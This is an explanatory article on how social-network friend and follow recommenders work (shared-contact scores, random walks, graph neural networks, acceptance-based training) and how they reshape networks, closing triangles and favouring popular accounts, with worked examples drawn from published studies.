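# Friend and follow recommenders: how AI systems rewire the social networks that shape their users' preferences

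## What friend and follow suggestions do to a social network

Friend and follow recommenders suggest accounts for users of a social networking service to connect with. Facebook and LinkedIn both call theirs "People You May Know", and Twitter, now X, introduced its own as "Who to Follow". They show a short list of names and faces, with a button beside each that either sends that person a request or subscribes the user to their posts.

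Much of what people read on social networks comes from the accounts they have connected to, so accepting a suggestion affects whose opinions, jokes and job advertisements reach them, sometimes for years. The companies also train their software on what users click, like and follow, which means the software learns from people whose networks it has already changed.

### Ties, triangles and similarity

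A social graph is the set of accounts on a service and the connections, or ties, between them. A tie can be mutual, like a Facebook friendship, or one-way, as when a football fan follows a player who does not follow back. *A Survey of Link Recommendation for Social Networks* (2015) uses the standard notation G = ⟨V, E⟩, where V is the set of accounts and E the set of existing ties. A people recommender, such as Who to Follow, picks from the pairs of accounts that are not yet in E. Five accounts can form ten friendships, so if four already exist, the recommender has six to choose from.

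Friend recommenders mostly suggest people who are already close to the user in the network. Suppose Ana works with Ben, and Ben goes climbing with Chloe, whom Ana has never met. If Ana and Chloe become friends, the three ties form a triangle. Sociologists call this process triadic closure. It also happens without software, for instance when Ana and Chloe meet at Ben's birthday party. A friend-of-friend recommendation proposes the same connection by showing Ana Chloe's profile.

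Homophily is the tendency of ties to join similar people more often than chance would. For example, if half of a company's staff are engineers, but eight in ten of a typical engineer's friends at work are engineers, the friendships are homophilous. Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018), in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*, distinguish two sources of homophily. Choice homophily comes from people's preferences, as when a keen chess player accepts requests mainly from other chess players. Induced homophily comes from whom people get the chance to meet, as when a pupil at a girls' school has mostly girls as friends, whatever her preferences. The two reinforce each other, because people who prefer their own kind form clusters, and anyone inside a cluster then meets more of the same kind through friends.

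A people recommender directly affects the second source, because it determines which strangers a user can accept. This makes the resulting social graph hard to interpret. A user whose contacts all vote the same way may have wanted that, or may have seen few alternatives.

A weak tie joins people who interact little or share few contacts, such as two former classmates who have not written to each other in years. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made weak ties famous by arguing that they bring news, especially of jobs, that close friends do not have. Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* describes one measure of tie strength, the proportion of two people's contacts that they have in common. Friend-of-friend suggestions can create weak or strong ties. Ana and Chloe share only Ben, so their tie would start out weak, while a tie between two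 people with forty contacts in common would start out strong.

### When the products appeared, and how many ties they make

LinkedIn was first, introducing People You May Know in 2006. According to a 2018 Gizmodo history, it initially showed the suggestions as advertisements, which drew the highest click-through rate in the site's history to that point. Facebook launched a feature with the same name in May 2008, using friend lists and details of education and work, among other things. Twitter launched Who to Follow on 30 July 2010. The commercial reason for these features was clear by 2010, when Lars Backstrom, the engineer then in charge of Facebook's version, said in a talk that "people with more friends use the site more". He also credited it with "a significant chunk of all friending on Facebook".

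Published estimates of the share of links that come from recommendations vary a good deal and need to be traced to their sources. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, write that some accounts attribute over 50 percent of links to algorithmic recommendations. They cite a web page by LinkedIn's engineering team about People You May Know, and they do not explain how LinkedIn counted. The figure is therefore a company's statement about its own product on a professional network, and it shouldn't be used as an estimate for Facebook or Instagram.

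Twitter's figure is lower and comes from a published paper. Goel, Gupta and colleagues (2015), nearly all of them Twitter employees, reported in *The Who-To-Follow System at Twitter* that more than one-eighth of all new connections on the network resulted directly from the system. The figure is old, and the platform has since changed owner and name.

Such shares are also hard to interpret because a tie credited to a suggestion may not have been caused by it. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) note that analysts typically count clicks on the "Follow" button beside a suggestion. That method overstates the effect when users would have found and followed the account anyway, and understates it when they see a suggestion but follow the account later from elsewhere. Su and colleagues instead counted all new ties on Twitter, treating the 2010 launch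 of suggestions as a natural experiment. The daily average rose 22 percent, from 7.7 million in the four weeks before the rollout to 9.5 million in the four weeks after it, so just under a fifth of the ties in the later period were extra. That is more than an eighth, though the two figures may not describe the same years. It seems safe to say that suggestions accounted for a substantial minority of new ties on Twitter in their first five years. The share may well be higher on LinkedIn.

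### The loop

The process by which suggestions could reshape both a network and its members has four steps.

1. The system suggests a tie. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, an explanation for users that the company last updated in December 2024, describes software that gathers candidates, including friends of friends and members of the same groups, and ranks them by how likely the user is to engage with each. Ana sees Chloe's name.

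2. Users accept some of the suggestions, and the graph changes. Ana sends a request and Chloe confirms it. Ana is now two steps away from everybody in Chloe's climbing club.

3. Users meet different people, and may come to want different things. Chloe's photographs of rock faces turn up in Ana's feed. Ana might take up climbing, or might scroll past them for the next five years.

4. The system trains on what users do next. At LinkedIn, Raghavan (2018), in *Building Near Realtime Contextual Recommendations for Active Communities on LinkedIn*, drew the arrangement as a circuit: the software estimates the probability that two members will connect, members see the suggestions, the service logs their responses, and the model trains on the log. The signals that Meta lists for Facebook include a user's recent likes, comments and shares, so a like that Ana gives to one of Chloe's photographs can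 enter, in a small way, the ranking of her next suggestions.

Computer scientists call it performative prediction when a forecast changes the outcome it forecasts, and this loop is a case of it.

New ties can also multiply without any retraining or change in users' tastes. Zhang and colleagues showed how in a simulation that began with 100 artificial accounts in two equal groups and added five newcomers at every time step. Each newcomer befriended some strangers and then some friends of those new friends. For part of the run, a recommender proposed additional ties to everyone, and the accounts accepted half of them. If the recommender has joined Ana to Chloe and a newcomer befriends Chloe, the newcomer can then meet Ana through her. The resulting tie between Ana and the newcomer would not exist without the earlier suggestion, even though no algorithm suggested it directly.

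These second-hand ties became more common the longer the recommender ran, and their share of new friend-of-friend ties held steady after the researchers switched it off. Some properties of the network, such as how strongly it divided into its two groups, drifted back towards the path they would have taken without suggestions. They did so faster in a comparison run where the researchers blocked the second-hand ties. The users were synthetic and followed simple rules, so the sizes of the effects mean little for any real platform. But the mechanism requires only that people sometimes meet new friends through existing ones. Where it operates, counting clicks on suggestions will miss part of their effect.

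### Suggesting a person and suggesting a film

Film recommenders also create a feedback loop, in which a viewer accepts a suggestion, the service records it, and the next suggestions reflect it. Recommending people differs in several ways, most obviously in duration. A film ends after two hours, but Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019) observe in *Beyond Personalization* that accepting a suggested connection on a service like Facebook or LinkedIn may begin a link of many years, with updates, news and photographs arriving throughout. That one decision leads to a long series of small exposures that the user never considered one by one.

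Friend suggestions also differ from film recommendations because, on a service with mutual ties, the other person has to confirm the connection. Abdollahpouri and colleagues note that users anticipate that person's reaction when they decide whether to act on a suggestion. Companies take it into account too. Facebook's software estimates the chance that a user will send a request and the chance that the recipient will accept it. At LinkedIn, Raghavan proposed judging the product by invitations "sent and accepted" instead of the earlier measure, invitations sent. One-way follows need no confirmation, so in that respect Who to Follow is more like a film recommender than People You May Know is.

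A tie also changes what third parties see. Facebook lets users limit friend requests to friends of friends, and the same setting shows their profile in People You May Know only to that group. But users don't control who is in the group, because anyone their friends accept joins it.

Data about one person can also connect other people to each other. Gizmodo reported that a psychiatrist's patient, a snowboarder in his thirties, showed her his Facebook friend suggestions in 2015. Many were much older people who looked unwell, and she recognised some of them as her other patients. She was not friends with any of her patients on Facebook and hardly used the site. Facebook probably linked the patients because they all had her contact details, though the reporters could only infer this. None of the patients had asked to be introduced to the others, and such an introduction discloses something about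 everyone involved.

Finally, accepting a suggestion changes the pool of candidates for later suggestions. Su and colleagues describe a basic friend-of-friend scheme for a network of follows, in which a user's candidates are the accounts followed by the accounts that user follows. If Ana follows one new account that itself follows 300 others, up to 300 candidates enter her pool at once. A film recommender differs in this respect, because watching a thriller may move other thrillers up a viewer's list but doesn't change which films are in the catalogue.

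### A changed network and changed preferences

Researchers have much better evidence that recommenders change the network than that they change what people want. Platforms record ties and roughly when they formed, which allowed the before-and-after comparison on Twitter. Platforms can also vary the suggestions on purpose. According to MIT News, LinkedIn adjusted People You May Know between 2015 and 2019 so that some users saw more suggestions of weak ties and others more of strong ones. In both cases, the outcome was a tie, which can be observed directly rather than inferred.

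A new tie may fail to change a user's preferences for several reasons. One is that the two people may hardly interact. Zhang and colleagues summarise an experiment on IBM's SocialBlue site in which friend-of-friend suggestions had the highest acceptance rate of the methods tested but produced the ties with the least activity.

A new tie can also change what a user does without changing what she wants. Suppose that before Ana met Chloe, two of every hundred posts in her feed were about climbing, and she opened one of them. Afterwards, twenty are about climbing, and she opens ten. Her clicks on climbing have risen tenfold, but she still opens half of the climbing posts she sees. Dividing clicks by posts shown avoids mistaking the extra clicks for a stronger interest, but it does not show whether Ana opens the posts because she likes climbing or because she likes Chloe. A preference, in the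 sense of what a person would choose or endorse, cannot be read from a raw count of behaviour, because the new tie has already changed what the user has the opportunity to do.

The researchers who have studied the network side most closely are cautious about how it affects what people see and think. Su and colleagues think the changes they found probably altered the diversity of information people consumed on Twitter, but they leave the analysis to future work. Zhang and colleagues plan to study how recommendations influence opinions. Asikainen and colleagues hold each person's attributes fixed in their model, and they acknowledge that this suits gender or religion better than political affiliation and opinions, which can change along with a person's ties.

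## How the systems choose whom to suggest

A large network has too many accounts for a recommender to compare every pair closely. VK, a Russian social network, has 194 million active users in its friendship graph, which makes about 19 quadrillion possible pairs. Engineers therefore split the work into stages. A method that needs little computation picks candidates for each user, and a model that needs more computation ranks them.

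*Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes how VK chooses whom to suggest. VK gathers candidates from several sources, including a formula based on shared friends and a learned model that searches for likely matches. A neural network scores each candidate, and a final ranking model combines that score with other information. The highest-ranked people appear in a sidebar, in a dedicated feed or while a new user sets up an account. VK logs each suggestion it shows, with the time and the user's response. A suggestion becomes a positive training example if the user adds the person, and a negative one if the user ignores or hides the suggestion. VK periodically retrains the neural network from scratch. It trained the published version on 1.4 billion logged suggestions.

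The first stage limits whom the later stages can suggest. *PAIR* (Shangguan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn feature that shows paying subscribers other subscribers' profiles to visit. Filters such as location, industry and seniority narrow the pool, a search then retrieves about 100 people, and a ranking model chooses the four the user sees. Someone the search doesn't retrieve cannot be suggested, however highly the ranking model would have scored them.

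### Counting shared contacts

The simplest way to score a candidate is to count the contacts that the two people share. If Γ(i) is the set of person i's contacts, the common-neighbours score is

CN(i, j) = |Γ(i) ∩ Γ(j)|

The idea behind it is triadic closure. Its weakness is that every shared contact counts the same. Two people who share a friend with 5,000 contacts may have nothing else in common, while two who share a friend with ten contacts may well belong to the same family or team. A measure that Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar published in 2003 therefore gives well-connected friends less weight:

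AA(i, j) = Σ 1 / log |Γ(k)|, summed over every shared contact k

With natural logarithms, the friend with ten contacts adds 0.43 to the score and the friend with 5,000 adds 0.12. VK still uses this formula to gather candidates.

A third method is the two-step random walk, which Su and colleagues use as a simplified model of Twitter's friend-of-friend algorithm. The walk starts at the user, moves to a randomly chosen account that the user follows, and moves again to a randomly chosen account that this one follows. A candidate's score is the chance that the walk ends there. If d(i) is the number of accounts that i follows, then

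P(i → j) = Σ 1/d(i) × 1/d(k), summed over every account k that i follows and that follows j

Suppose user u follows a, b and c. Account a follows x and y, b follows only x, and c follows y, z and w. The walk goes to a, b or c with probability 1/3 each. It can reach x through a or b, so the chance of suggesting x is 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2. It can reach y through a or c, so the chance for y is 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/18. It can reach z and w only through c, so the chance for each is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

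| Candidate | Shared contacts | Adamic–Adar score, treating all ties as mutual | Chance in a two-step walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 2.35 | 1/2 |
| y | 2 | 1.63 | 5/18 |
| z | 1 | 0.72 | 1/9 |
| w | 1 | 0.72 | 1/9 |

Counting shared contacts ranks x and y equally. The other two methods rank x first because b has so few ties that its link to x counts heavily, while c's weight is split among three accounts. The walk also suggests accounts roughly in proportion to their number of followers, as Su and colleagues prove for a random network.

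### What one accepted suggestion changes

Now suppose that u accepts the suggestion and follows x. Suppose also that x follows two accounts, y and t, and that none of a, b and c follow t. The next walk starts with a choice among four accounts, at 1/4 each. It reaches t with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and z and w with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 each. It can now reach y through three accounts, for a total of 1/3. It reaches x with the remaining probability of 3/8, but the system drops x because u already follows it. Among the remaining candidates, y has a chance of 8/15, t has 1/5, and z and w have 2/15 each.

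If u had dismissed x, the chances would have been 5/9 for y and 2/9 each for z and w, and t would not have been a candidate. Accepting x brought in t, a stranger who now ranks above two people from the previous round.

The change also affects other users. Someone who follows only u used to have a, b and c as candidates, and may now see x as well, with probability 1/4. And u will start to see posts from x, which matters a good deal on a service like LinkedIn, where content from connections and follows makes up over 70 percent of the feed, according to *Connected Content Retriever* (2026).

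### Longer walks and stronger ties

A two-step walk never gets past friends of friends. Personalised PageRank, also known as a random walk with restart, lets the walk continue but sends it back to the user with a fixed probability α at every step. The chance of moving from account i to account j is

Q(i, j) = (1 − α) × Q′(i, j) + α × 1(j = s)

where s is the user who will receive the suggestions, Q′(i, j) is the chance of an ordinary step from i to j, and 1(j = s) equals 1 if j is that user and 0 otherwise. Each account's score is the share of time that the walk spends there in the long run.

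The restart probability, α, controls how far the walk strays. In *Supervised Random Walks*, Backstrom and Leskovec (2010) show that as α approaches 1, the method ranks friends of friends in the same way as the two-step walk. At α = 0, in a network of mutual ties, each account's score depends only on how many contacts it has, wherever the walk starts. In their tests on real networks, an α of 0.3 worked best when all ties counted equally.

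Twitter built the early version of Who to Follow on walks of this kind. *WTF* (Gupta, Goel and colleagues, 2013) explains that the software first used personalised PageRank to find a user's "circle of trust", about 500 accounts. A second algorithm, SALSA, then moved back and forth between the circle and the accounts its members followed. An account scored well if many members of the circle followed it, especially members who also followed other accounts in common. The standard version of the product blended the results of about 20 algorithms, so no single formula determined what users saw.

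All of these walks treat a user's best friend and a person she met once at a conference as equally good routes to new people. Backstrom and Leskovec instead learn from data how much each tie should count. Their method describes every existing friendship on Facebook by features such as its age, who sent the request, and how likely the two people are to communicate or look at each other's profiles. A function with adjustable weights w turns these features into a strength, and the walk takes strong ties more often than weak ones. Training then looks for weights that minimise

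‖w‖² + λ Σ h(p_l − p_d)

Here p_d is the walk's score for someone the user later befriended, and p_l is its score for someone she did not. The penalty h grows when p_l exceeds p_d, the term ‖w‖² keeps the weights small, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Backstrom and Leskovec tried this on Facebook's Icelandic network, which had more than 174,000 members, or 55 percent of the country's population. They took 200 active users and predicted whom each would befriend between November 2009 and January 2010. They considered only friends of friends, partly to save computation and partly because 92 percent of the network's new friendships were between such pairs. The method beat the alternatives they compared it with. But People You May Know was already producing many of Facebook's new ties, so some of the friendships they counted as right answers will have been its suggestions.

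### Learned embeddings

Newer systems represent each account by a list of numbers called an embedding. To score a pair of accounts, the software typically multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training on data adjusts the numbers so that pairs likely to connect get high totals.

A graph neural network uses the social graph to compute a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each account. In each round it mixes an account's numbers with those of its contacts, so after two rounds the numbers also reflect contacts of contacts. VK's graph neural network uses two rounds and samples up to 30 contacts per account in each. It gives every user two embeddings, one for receiving suggestions and one for appearing in them, because the people someone wants to add may differ from the people who want to add her. In a two-week experiment, adding this network's scores to VK's ranking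 model raised friend additions from recommendations by 16 percent and the number of people who added a suggested friend by 11.5 percent.

Looking further than two steps from a member seems to add little accuracy. *LiGNN* (2024), a paper from LinkedIn, tested ways of choosing which part of the network around a member to feed into a graph neural network. Compared with a simpler method, personalised PageRank improved accuracy by 2.1 percent when limited to two steps and by 2.3 percent with longer walks. LinkedIn chose the two-step version, which ran three times faster.

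Embeddings also change how a company gathers candidates. *GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Snapchat used to find candidates mainly by tracing ties outwards from the user, for instance to friends of friends. It now relies most heavily on a search for accounts with similar embeddings, which need not share a friend with the user. The engineers found that searching around the user's own embedding could miss relevant people, so Snapchat now searches around the embeddings of the user's friends, which resembles a looser form of the friend-of-friend method.

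Snapchat's engineers also changed the graph, which at first contained all friendships among recently active users. They replaced these with ties between people who had recently interacted, which made the graph much sparser and the suggestions better. As a result, when a user stops messaging an old friend, that friend no longer influences her suggestions, even though the two are still friends on the app.

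### Acceptance as the training target

In academic work on link prediction, a model usually sees a network at one moment and has to guess which ties will appear later. VK's model has a different task, which Utushkin and colleagues sum up as "we predict acceptance, not edge formation in the wild". For each suggestion that VK has shown, the training loss is

−[y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)]

where f is the probability that the model gave to acceptance, and y is 1 if the user added the person and 0 if not. If the user accepts, a prediction of 0.9 costs the model 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 costs it 2.30. Nothing in the formula depends on what happens after the click. A user who adds a former colleague out of politeness and never speaks to him produces the same positive example as a user who finds a close friend. The model learns which ties people will accept, and it can serve users well only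 to the extent that they accept the ties that are good for them.

Twitter's engineers saw this problem early. They tracked the follow-through rate, the number of follows divided by the number of suggestions shown, but Gupta and colleagues warn that it does not measure the quality of suggestions because some follows are worth more than others. The rate also varies by user, since new users follow accounts more readily than experienced users whose timelines are already full. Twitter therefore also measured how much users engaged with an account in a set period after following it. This takes longer to collect and still measures only behaviour. A user may reply every day to an account she would be happier without.

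The LinkedIn feature in *PAIR* measures something further from the user's interests, because its model learns from clicks on profiles rather than accepted invitations. Shangguan and colleagues explain that the resulting visits trigger "Who viewed your profile" notifications, which help persuade subscribers that their membership is worth paying for. In an experiment, the new model raised the click-through rate by 7.5 percent and subscriber retention by 2.1 percent. Subscribers may have stayed because they met useful people, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone found a job or a client.

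Learning from acceptance is also circular, because a recommender only gets responses to the people it shows. Suppose the system in the worked example shows u only the top candidate, x. If u follows x, the log records a success but contains nothing about w, whom u might have liked much better. A model trained on many such records will learn to tell good suggestions from bad ones among the kinds of people the old system tended to suggest, and will learn much less about everyone else.

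An accepted suggestion enters the next model's training data twice, as a positive example in the log and as a tie in the graph from which the model computes its embeddings. To keep the answer out of the model's input, VK's engineers hide all friendships formed after each logged suggestion or in the half hour before it. This makes the test of the model fair, but ties that came from older suggestions stay in the graph and look the same as other ties.

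Shangguan and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits selection bias from the previous system. For every profile a user clicked, the training data include three that the user did not click, preferably ones the user saw. When there are too few of those, the engineers add random subscribers, so the model learns to rank these people below the clicked profile even though the user never had the chance to choose them. They suggest that future versions could weaken the feedback loop by using more exploration in sampling.

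Their system also has a faster loop that needs no retraining. It combines a user's profile with the last ten profiles she clicked, so a few clicks on recruiters can lead it to suggest more recruiters as soon as it updates her click history.

### Shared contacts and shared interests

Methods based on shared contacts favour ties within existing circles, such as those of colleagues, classmates or relatives. Many of these ties start out strong. Methods based on interests can suggest two beekeepers to each other even if they live in different countries and have no contacts in common. Their tie would start out weak, although they may be very alike.

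People also connect for reasons other than similar interests. Gupta and colleagues distinguish accounts that a user is "interested in" from accounts that are "similar to" the user. A basketball fan may want to follow a sports channel without resembling it. On LinkedIn, an engineer looking for work clicks on recruiters and hiring managers more than on other engineers. Shangguan and colleagues found that a general-purpose language model, which places people with similar profiles close together, predicted such clicks poorly. It scored 0.19 on their measure of how well a system ranks the profiles that users click, while the model they had trained on clicks scored 0.45.

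The two kinds of signal pick out different ties. In *Revisiting Link Prediction*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2023) ranked possible links in networks of scientific papers and co-authors, once by network structure and once by the similarity of the items. The top quarters of these two rankings overlapped much less than the top quarters of rankings from two structural methods. Graph neural networks designed for link prediction also did consistently worse on links that similarity explained best. None of the networks studied were friendship networks, where the size of the gap may differ, but the result suggests that a recommender built on such a graph neural network could miss the two beekeepers.

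In VK's tests, a user's place in the social graph predicted which suggestions they accepted better than basic profile features did. Utushkin and colleagues measured how often their model ranked an accepted suggestion above one that the user had not accepted, where guessing would score 0.50. The model scored 0.52 with only profile features, 0.60 with only learned representations of each user's place in the graph, and 0.63 with both. The profile features were gender, age and number of friends, which reveal almost nothing about a person's interests, so the tests don't show how well a good description of those interests would have done. The social graph also reflects people's interests, which is why Meta can use it to recommend videos, as *ConnectionMind* (2026) describes.

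Su and colleagues write that friend-of-friend systems typically outperform content-based ones, partly because social networks provide only weak signals about interests and partly because closeness seems to have value in itself. Their advantage may also depend on how success is measured. People readily accept suggestions of someone they already know, so measuring acceptance favours systems that use shared contacts. Measuring later activity instead would have reversed the result of the SocialBlue experiment.

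## Closed triangles and popular accounts

People also close triangles without software, so a network full of triangles does not show that a recommender put them there. How much suggestions add depends partly on how strongly a shared contact already draws two strangers together.

### How readily people close triangles

Researchers have usually estimated how the chance of a new tie varies with the number of shared contacts by comparing two snapshots of one network. The University at Albany's *Outline of the Methodology for Tracking Link Formation in Online Data* (2015) sets out the procedure, which Kossinets and Watts used in 2006. For each number k, a researcher lists the pairs of people who share exactly k contacts but have no tie in the first snapshot, then calculates the fraction of those pairs that have a tie in the second. If the fraction rises with k, shared contacts predict new ties.

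Mutual friends may not cause new connections, however. Ana and Chloe might connect because Ben is a friend of both, because they keep meeting at Ben's barbecues, or because all three love climbing. Snapshots of the network before and after they connect would look the same in all three cases.

Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025), in *The invisible handshake*, describe an experiment on X that isolates the first of these explanations. They created bot accounts that looked like ordinary people. Suppose Chloe is one of the bots. She followed active users who were not influencers, and some of them, such as Ben, quickly followed back. The researchers then found thousands of people like Ana, who followed Ben but had no connection to the bots. Chloe followed Ana, and the researchers recorded whether Ana followed back.

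The researchers randomized what Ana saw. In one group, they left Ben's tie to Chloe in place, so Chloe's profile showed Ana that Ben followed Chloe. In the control group, they first broke that tie by briefly blocking and unblocking accounts, so the profile showed no mutual contact. In some alternative control groups, users instead received a follow from a different bot that had never had a tie to Ben.

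Seeing one mutual contact made people 35 percent more likely to follow the bot back. If 20 in 100 people would have followed back without the cue, 27 would have with it. The published paper, *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, also reports a larger effect among people who had interacted more with the shared contact. This fits sociological theory, which predicts that triangles close most readily when the existing ties are strong.

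The effect is still much smaller than the snapshot studies suggest. Those studies also pick up shared interests and repeated meetings, which randomisation removes. The cue in the experiment was about as weak as it could be, a single familiar name on a stranger's profile, whereas people in real networks may share dozens of contacts. The bot also always followed first, so the subjects were returning a follow rather than responding to a suggestion. The experiment is good evidence that a shared contact matters in itself, but the 35 percent is not an estimate of the effect of a friend-of-friend recommender.

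Platforms decide whether users see this cue. Twitter's Who to Follow named mutual contacts beside many of its suggestions from the start. In November 2026, Snapchat introduced Mutual Friends, which lists the friends a user shares with the owner of a profile. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *Snapchat will show more info on mutual friends* that the app already showed how many friends two people shared, so only the names are new. Names may well persuade users more than a number does, because Ana can't tell from a number whether the mutual friend is Ben, whom she talks to every day, or someone she hardly remembers. But the list is off by default and appears only if both people have switched it on, which will limit its effect.

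Hutchinson connects the feature to Snapchat's stagnating user numbers in the United States and Europe, which give the company a reason to seek more activity from its existing users. For those users, another closed triangle may be less useful than a tie to someone further away. Mosleh points out that friends of friends often have the same information, and closing triangles can also amplify homophily.

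### Introductions by prominent accounts

People also close triangles when someone they follow draws attention to a third person. In *Emergent structures of attention on social media are driven by amplification*, Smith, Green and colleagues (2025) call those who draw attention to others on a large scale "attention brokers". They studied two on Twitter. Jorts the Cat is a humorous account that promotes trade unions and has about 200,000 followers. The novelist J. K. Rowling has over 14 million followers and often retweets accounts that share her views on transgender issues.

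For each account that one of the brokers retweeted, the researchers counted new followers in the two weeks before and the two weeks after the first retweet. They also compared people who already followed the broker with people who did not, because a before-and-after count alone would be misleading if the post was already going viral when the broker shared it.

Suppose that 2 in every 100,000 of Jorts's followers start following a certain union organiser each day before the retweet, and 10 do after it. Among other users, the rate rises from 1 to 3. The method subtracts the second increase, 2, from the first, 8, and attributes the remaining 6 to the retweet.

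On the day of the retweet, the brokers' followers started following the retweeted accounts at a significantly higher rate. This was true for both brokers, and for accounts connected with their causes as well as others. The brokers' followers were already somewhat more inclined than the other group to follow these accounts. But for the union accounts that Jorts retweeted, the gap between the two groups' underlying trends would have had to grow to more than four times its largest size before the retweet to explain away the result.

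Some of these ties would have formed anyway. A few days after Rowling's retweets, her followers were following certain accounts at slightly below the normal rate, probably because people who would have followed later had already done so. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that Twitter's feed and follow suggestions may have affected the results, so algorithms may have helped make these introductions.

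Exposure to a large audience can bring opportunities as well as followers. *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* describes a field experiment in which established economists promoted job candidates' papers on Twitter during the 2022–2023 hiring season for academic economists. According to Smith and colleagues, promotion by a prominent economist significantly increased a candidate's success.

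### From triangles to popularity

Closing triangles tends to favour people who already have many contacts. An account with 1,000 followers is a friend of a friend to anyone who follows one of those 1,000 people, while an account with three followers can reach new ones only through those three. *Trust based attachment* uses a computer model in which newcomers connect to a random contact of a random contact. The resulting network has a few accounts with very many ties and a great many with few.

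This is a form of cumulative advantage, in which those who already have more gain more. In *Micro-Structural Foundations of Network Inequality*, De Vaan and Wang describe a field experiment at a conference. They made opportunities to meet contacts of contacts highly visible to some randomly chosen attendees and obscured them for others. When the opportunities were obscured, the tendency of well-connected people to become even better connected almost disappeared. A friend-of-friend recommender shows users such opportunities every time they open the app.

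### Twitter before and after Who to Follow

Su and colleagues used the launch of Who to Follow in the summer of 2010 to look for both effects across an entire platform. New ties rose by 22 percent, and their composition changed.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| New ties per day | 7.7 million | 9.5 million |
| New ties that closed at least one triangle | 72% | 75% |
| Median number of triangles closed by a new tie | 5 | 7 |
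| New ties in which the other account also followed the user, then or later | 38% | 36% |
| New ties to accounts with more than 10,000 followers | 25% | 29% |

Most of these changes look small because they average the extra ties with a much larger number that would have formed anyway. If 7.7 million new ties a day would still have formed without the recommender, with the same mix as before, then the extra 1.8 million account for the whole change. By this rough estimate, almost nine in ten of the extra ties closed a triangle, and nearly half went to accounts with more than 10,000 followers, compared with a quarter of ties before the launch. Only a little over a quarter of the extra ties were reciprocated. The figures in the table are rounded, so these estimates could be off by several percentage points, but the extra ties clearly differed from the usual ones.

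Twitter users formed more mutual ties after the launch, but reciprocity fell because one-way ties grew faster. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives about 2.9 million reciprocated ties a day before the launch and 3.4 million after it. Su and colleagues attribute the fall in reciprocity to the popularity of the accounts people were following, since a celebrity is unlikely to know her followers or follow them back.

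The number of triangles closed per tie rose more noticeably than the share of ties that closed at least one. Friend-of-friend algorithms favour people who share several contacts with the user, and a tie to such a person closes one triangle for each shared contact.

To see who benefited, the researchers grouped accounts by how many followers they had 30 days before the launch, then compared how many new followers each group gained in the four weeks before and after it. After the launch, accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers gained new followers roughly 15 percent faster, and those with 100,000 or more about 50 percent faster. Suggestions helped accounts of every size, which supports the hope that recommenders bring attention to little-known people. But they helped the most popular accounts far more, a tendency that an IBM experiment with friend-of-friend suggestions had also found.

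### Why the popular accounts gained more

An obvious explanation would be that the algorithm suggested celebrities out of proportion to their popularity. Su and colleagues show mathematically that a basic friend-of-friend scheme does not do this. Their theorem concerns the two-step random walk. If f(j) is the number of followers that account j has, and |E| is the number of ties in the network, the chance that the walk from user i suggests j is

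P(i → j) = f(j)/|E| × (1 − ε)

The correction is ε = (f(i)/d(i)) / (|E| − 1), where d(i) is the number of accounts that i follows. It reflects the walk's additional chance of leading back to i. It is usually tiny in a large network. For example, in a network with a million ties, if i has 100 followers and follows 50 accounts, ε is about two millionths.

The theorem assumes a network in which every account keeps its number of followers and follows, but who follows whom is random. The second step of the walk is then about equally likely to follow any of the million ties, so it reaches an account with 500 followers with probability 500/1,000,000, or 0.05 percent, and an account with five followers with probability 0.0005 percent. The first account receives a hundred times as many suggestions but also has a hundred times as many followers, so both accounts receive the same number of suggestions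 per follower.

Data from Twitter fit the theorem fairly well, even though real networks are not random. In one week of October 2015, the number of suggestions per follower varied by no more than a factor of two between accounts with a handful of followers and accounts with more than ten million. The most popular accounts received fewer suggestions per follower than the rest, probably because Twitter had adjusted its algorithm to make suggestions more diverse.

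If every account is suggested in proportion to its number of followers, and users accept suggestions equally often, every account should gain the same percentage of extra followers. The difference comes from how fast accounts grow without suggestions. Before the launch, accounts with more than a million followers grew by about 0.1 percent a day, while those with 100 to 1,000 followers grew by about 0.3 percent. One likely reason is that a popular account's followers share many of their own followers. An account with 1,000 followers typically had about a million distinct followers of followers, or 1,000 for each follower. An account with a million followers had about ten million, or ten for each follower, so it had fewer new people to reach for its size.

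Su and colleagues express the consequence as a lemma. Let g(x) be the number of new followers that an account with x followers gains each day without suggestions, and let cx be the number that suggestions add, where c is a constant. The ratio of the new growth to the old is

z(x) = (g(x) + cx) / g(x) = 1 + cx/g(x)

If g is positive and concave, meaning that each additional follower adds no more to daily growth than the one before, then x/g(x) rises with x. The ratio z therefore rises too, and larger accounts get a larger percentage boost to their growth.

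For example, suppose that suggestions add 0.05 percent a day to every account's followers.

| | Account with 1,000 followers | Account with 1 million followers |
|---|---|---|
| Daily growth without suggestions | 0.3%, or 3 followers | 0.1%, or 1,000 followers |
| Added by suggestions | 0.05%, or half a follower | 0.05%, or 500 followers |
| Daily growth with suggestions | 0.35%, or 3.5 followers | 0.15%, or 1,500 followers |
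| Boost to growth | 17% | 50% |

These boosts are close to the observed 15 and 50 percent. But the match does not confirm the explanation, because Su and colleagues chose the 0.05 percent figure to illustrate their argument and did not measure it.

In this example, the small account still grows faster in percentage terms, by 0.35 percent a day compared with 0.15 percent. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, as it was before, so suggestions leave the ratio between the two accounts' follower counts on almost the same course. However, the large account's share of new follows rises. It now gains about 429 new followers for each one that the small account gains, up from about 333.

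Popular accounts also benefit from higher acceptance rates. In the 2015 data, when Twitter suggested the most popular accounts, users followed them more than three times as often as average. With triple the acceptance rate, an account that received only half as many suggestions per follower as others would still gain one and a half times as many new followers per existing follower. This would increase the ratio of large accounts' followers to small accounts', which suggestions proportional to follower count would hardly change on their own.

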